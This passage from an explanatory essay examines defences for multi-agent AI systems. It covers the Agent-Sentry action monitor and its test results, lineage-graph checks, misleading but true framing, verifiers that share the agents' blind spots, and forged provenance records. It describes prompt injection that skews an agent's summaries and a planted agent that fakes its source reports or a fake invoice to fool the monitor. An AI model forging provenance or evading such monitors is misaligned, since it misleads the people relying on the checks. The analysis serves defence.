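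The count is one signal among many, and the paper doesn't report how much it contributes by itself. The full system also uses other patterns, a list of known values from trusted sources, and a language model that judges the remaining doubtful cases. The paper reports that it blocks 94.3% of successful attacks and allows 95.1% of normal runs on two existing benchmarks, but the rules were built from the same runs used for testing. When tested on a held-out fifth of the runs, the rule-based system blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of normal runs.

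In a debate, the same idea would mean counting how many agents have passed on a claim since someone last checked it against a trusted document. That would require a different system, because *Agent-Sentry* inspects only actions. It does not cover injected instructions that make an agent summarise an email wrongly, and a slanted summary could mislead the supplier group.

### When the record is complete and the group is still wrong

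A claim can have excellent sources and still be false. Suppose a clerk enters another company's failed audit under A's name in the official register. The resulting message is authentic, unaltered, and from the best available source. Once software using a lineage graph had confirmed the failed audit, it would pass every repetition and send back any message correctly saying that A had passed. *From Spark to Fire* doesn't test this case. An owner could reduce the danger by letting a new document reopen a confirmed claim, though an attacker could also submit a document to reopen one.

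Selective framing can mislead even when every claim is true. "A delivered late three times last year, and B only twice" may be accurate, but if A made 400 deliveries and B made 40, A was late 0.75% of the time and B 5%. Software that checks the two claims separately would find support for both and let them through. The comparison misleads because it omits the totals, and checks on individual claims don't detect omissions. The firm could require every comparison of lateness to include the number of deliveries, but it would have to anticipate each omission and write a rule for it.

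Verification is also less useful when the verifier tends to make the same mistakes as the agents. If the agents state 100 falsehoods, a verifier that misses 20%, independently of the agents' errors, accepts 20 of them, while one that shares their training might accept 70. Debate has a similar weakness, since it only reduces the effect of a shared false premise. Checking a claim against the audit register is safer than asking another model whether the claim sounds right, provided the verifier reads the register itself and not the group's summary of it.

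A planted agent can also forge the record, for example by attributing a claim it invented to the register. *Agent-Sentry* is vulnerable to this because it relies on the monitored agent to report where each value came from. The system compares those reports with the text of the sources, so it can catch an agent that attributes an emailed account number to the user. But it can't reliably catch a realistic fake invoice, in which the false number appears where a genuine one would. Records written by the surrounding software are harder to forge than an agent's own reports, but whoever controls that software or its signing key can still falsify them.

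The systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed offer little protection against such falsification. Few works report records that reveal later tampering or that an outside party has vouched for. None of the benchmarks in their 25-entry catalogue evaluates a complete chain of provenance. The survey is a curated selection and no independent reader checked its coding, so a suitable benchmark may exist outside it. For now, a firm that buys a provenance system will probably have to test it on its own decisions, for instance by planting a false audit report in one document and checking whether the record traces the final recommendation back to it.
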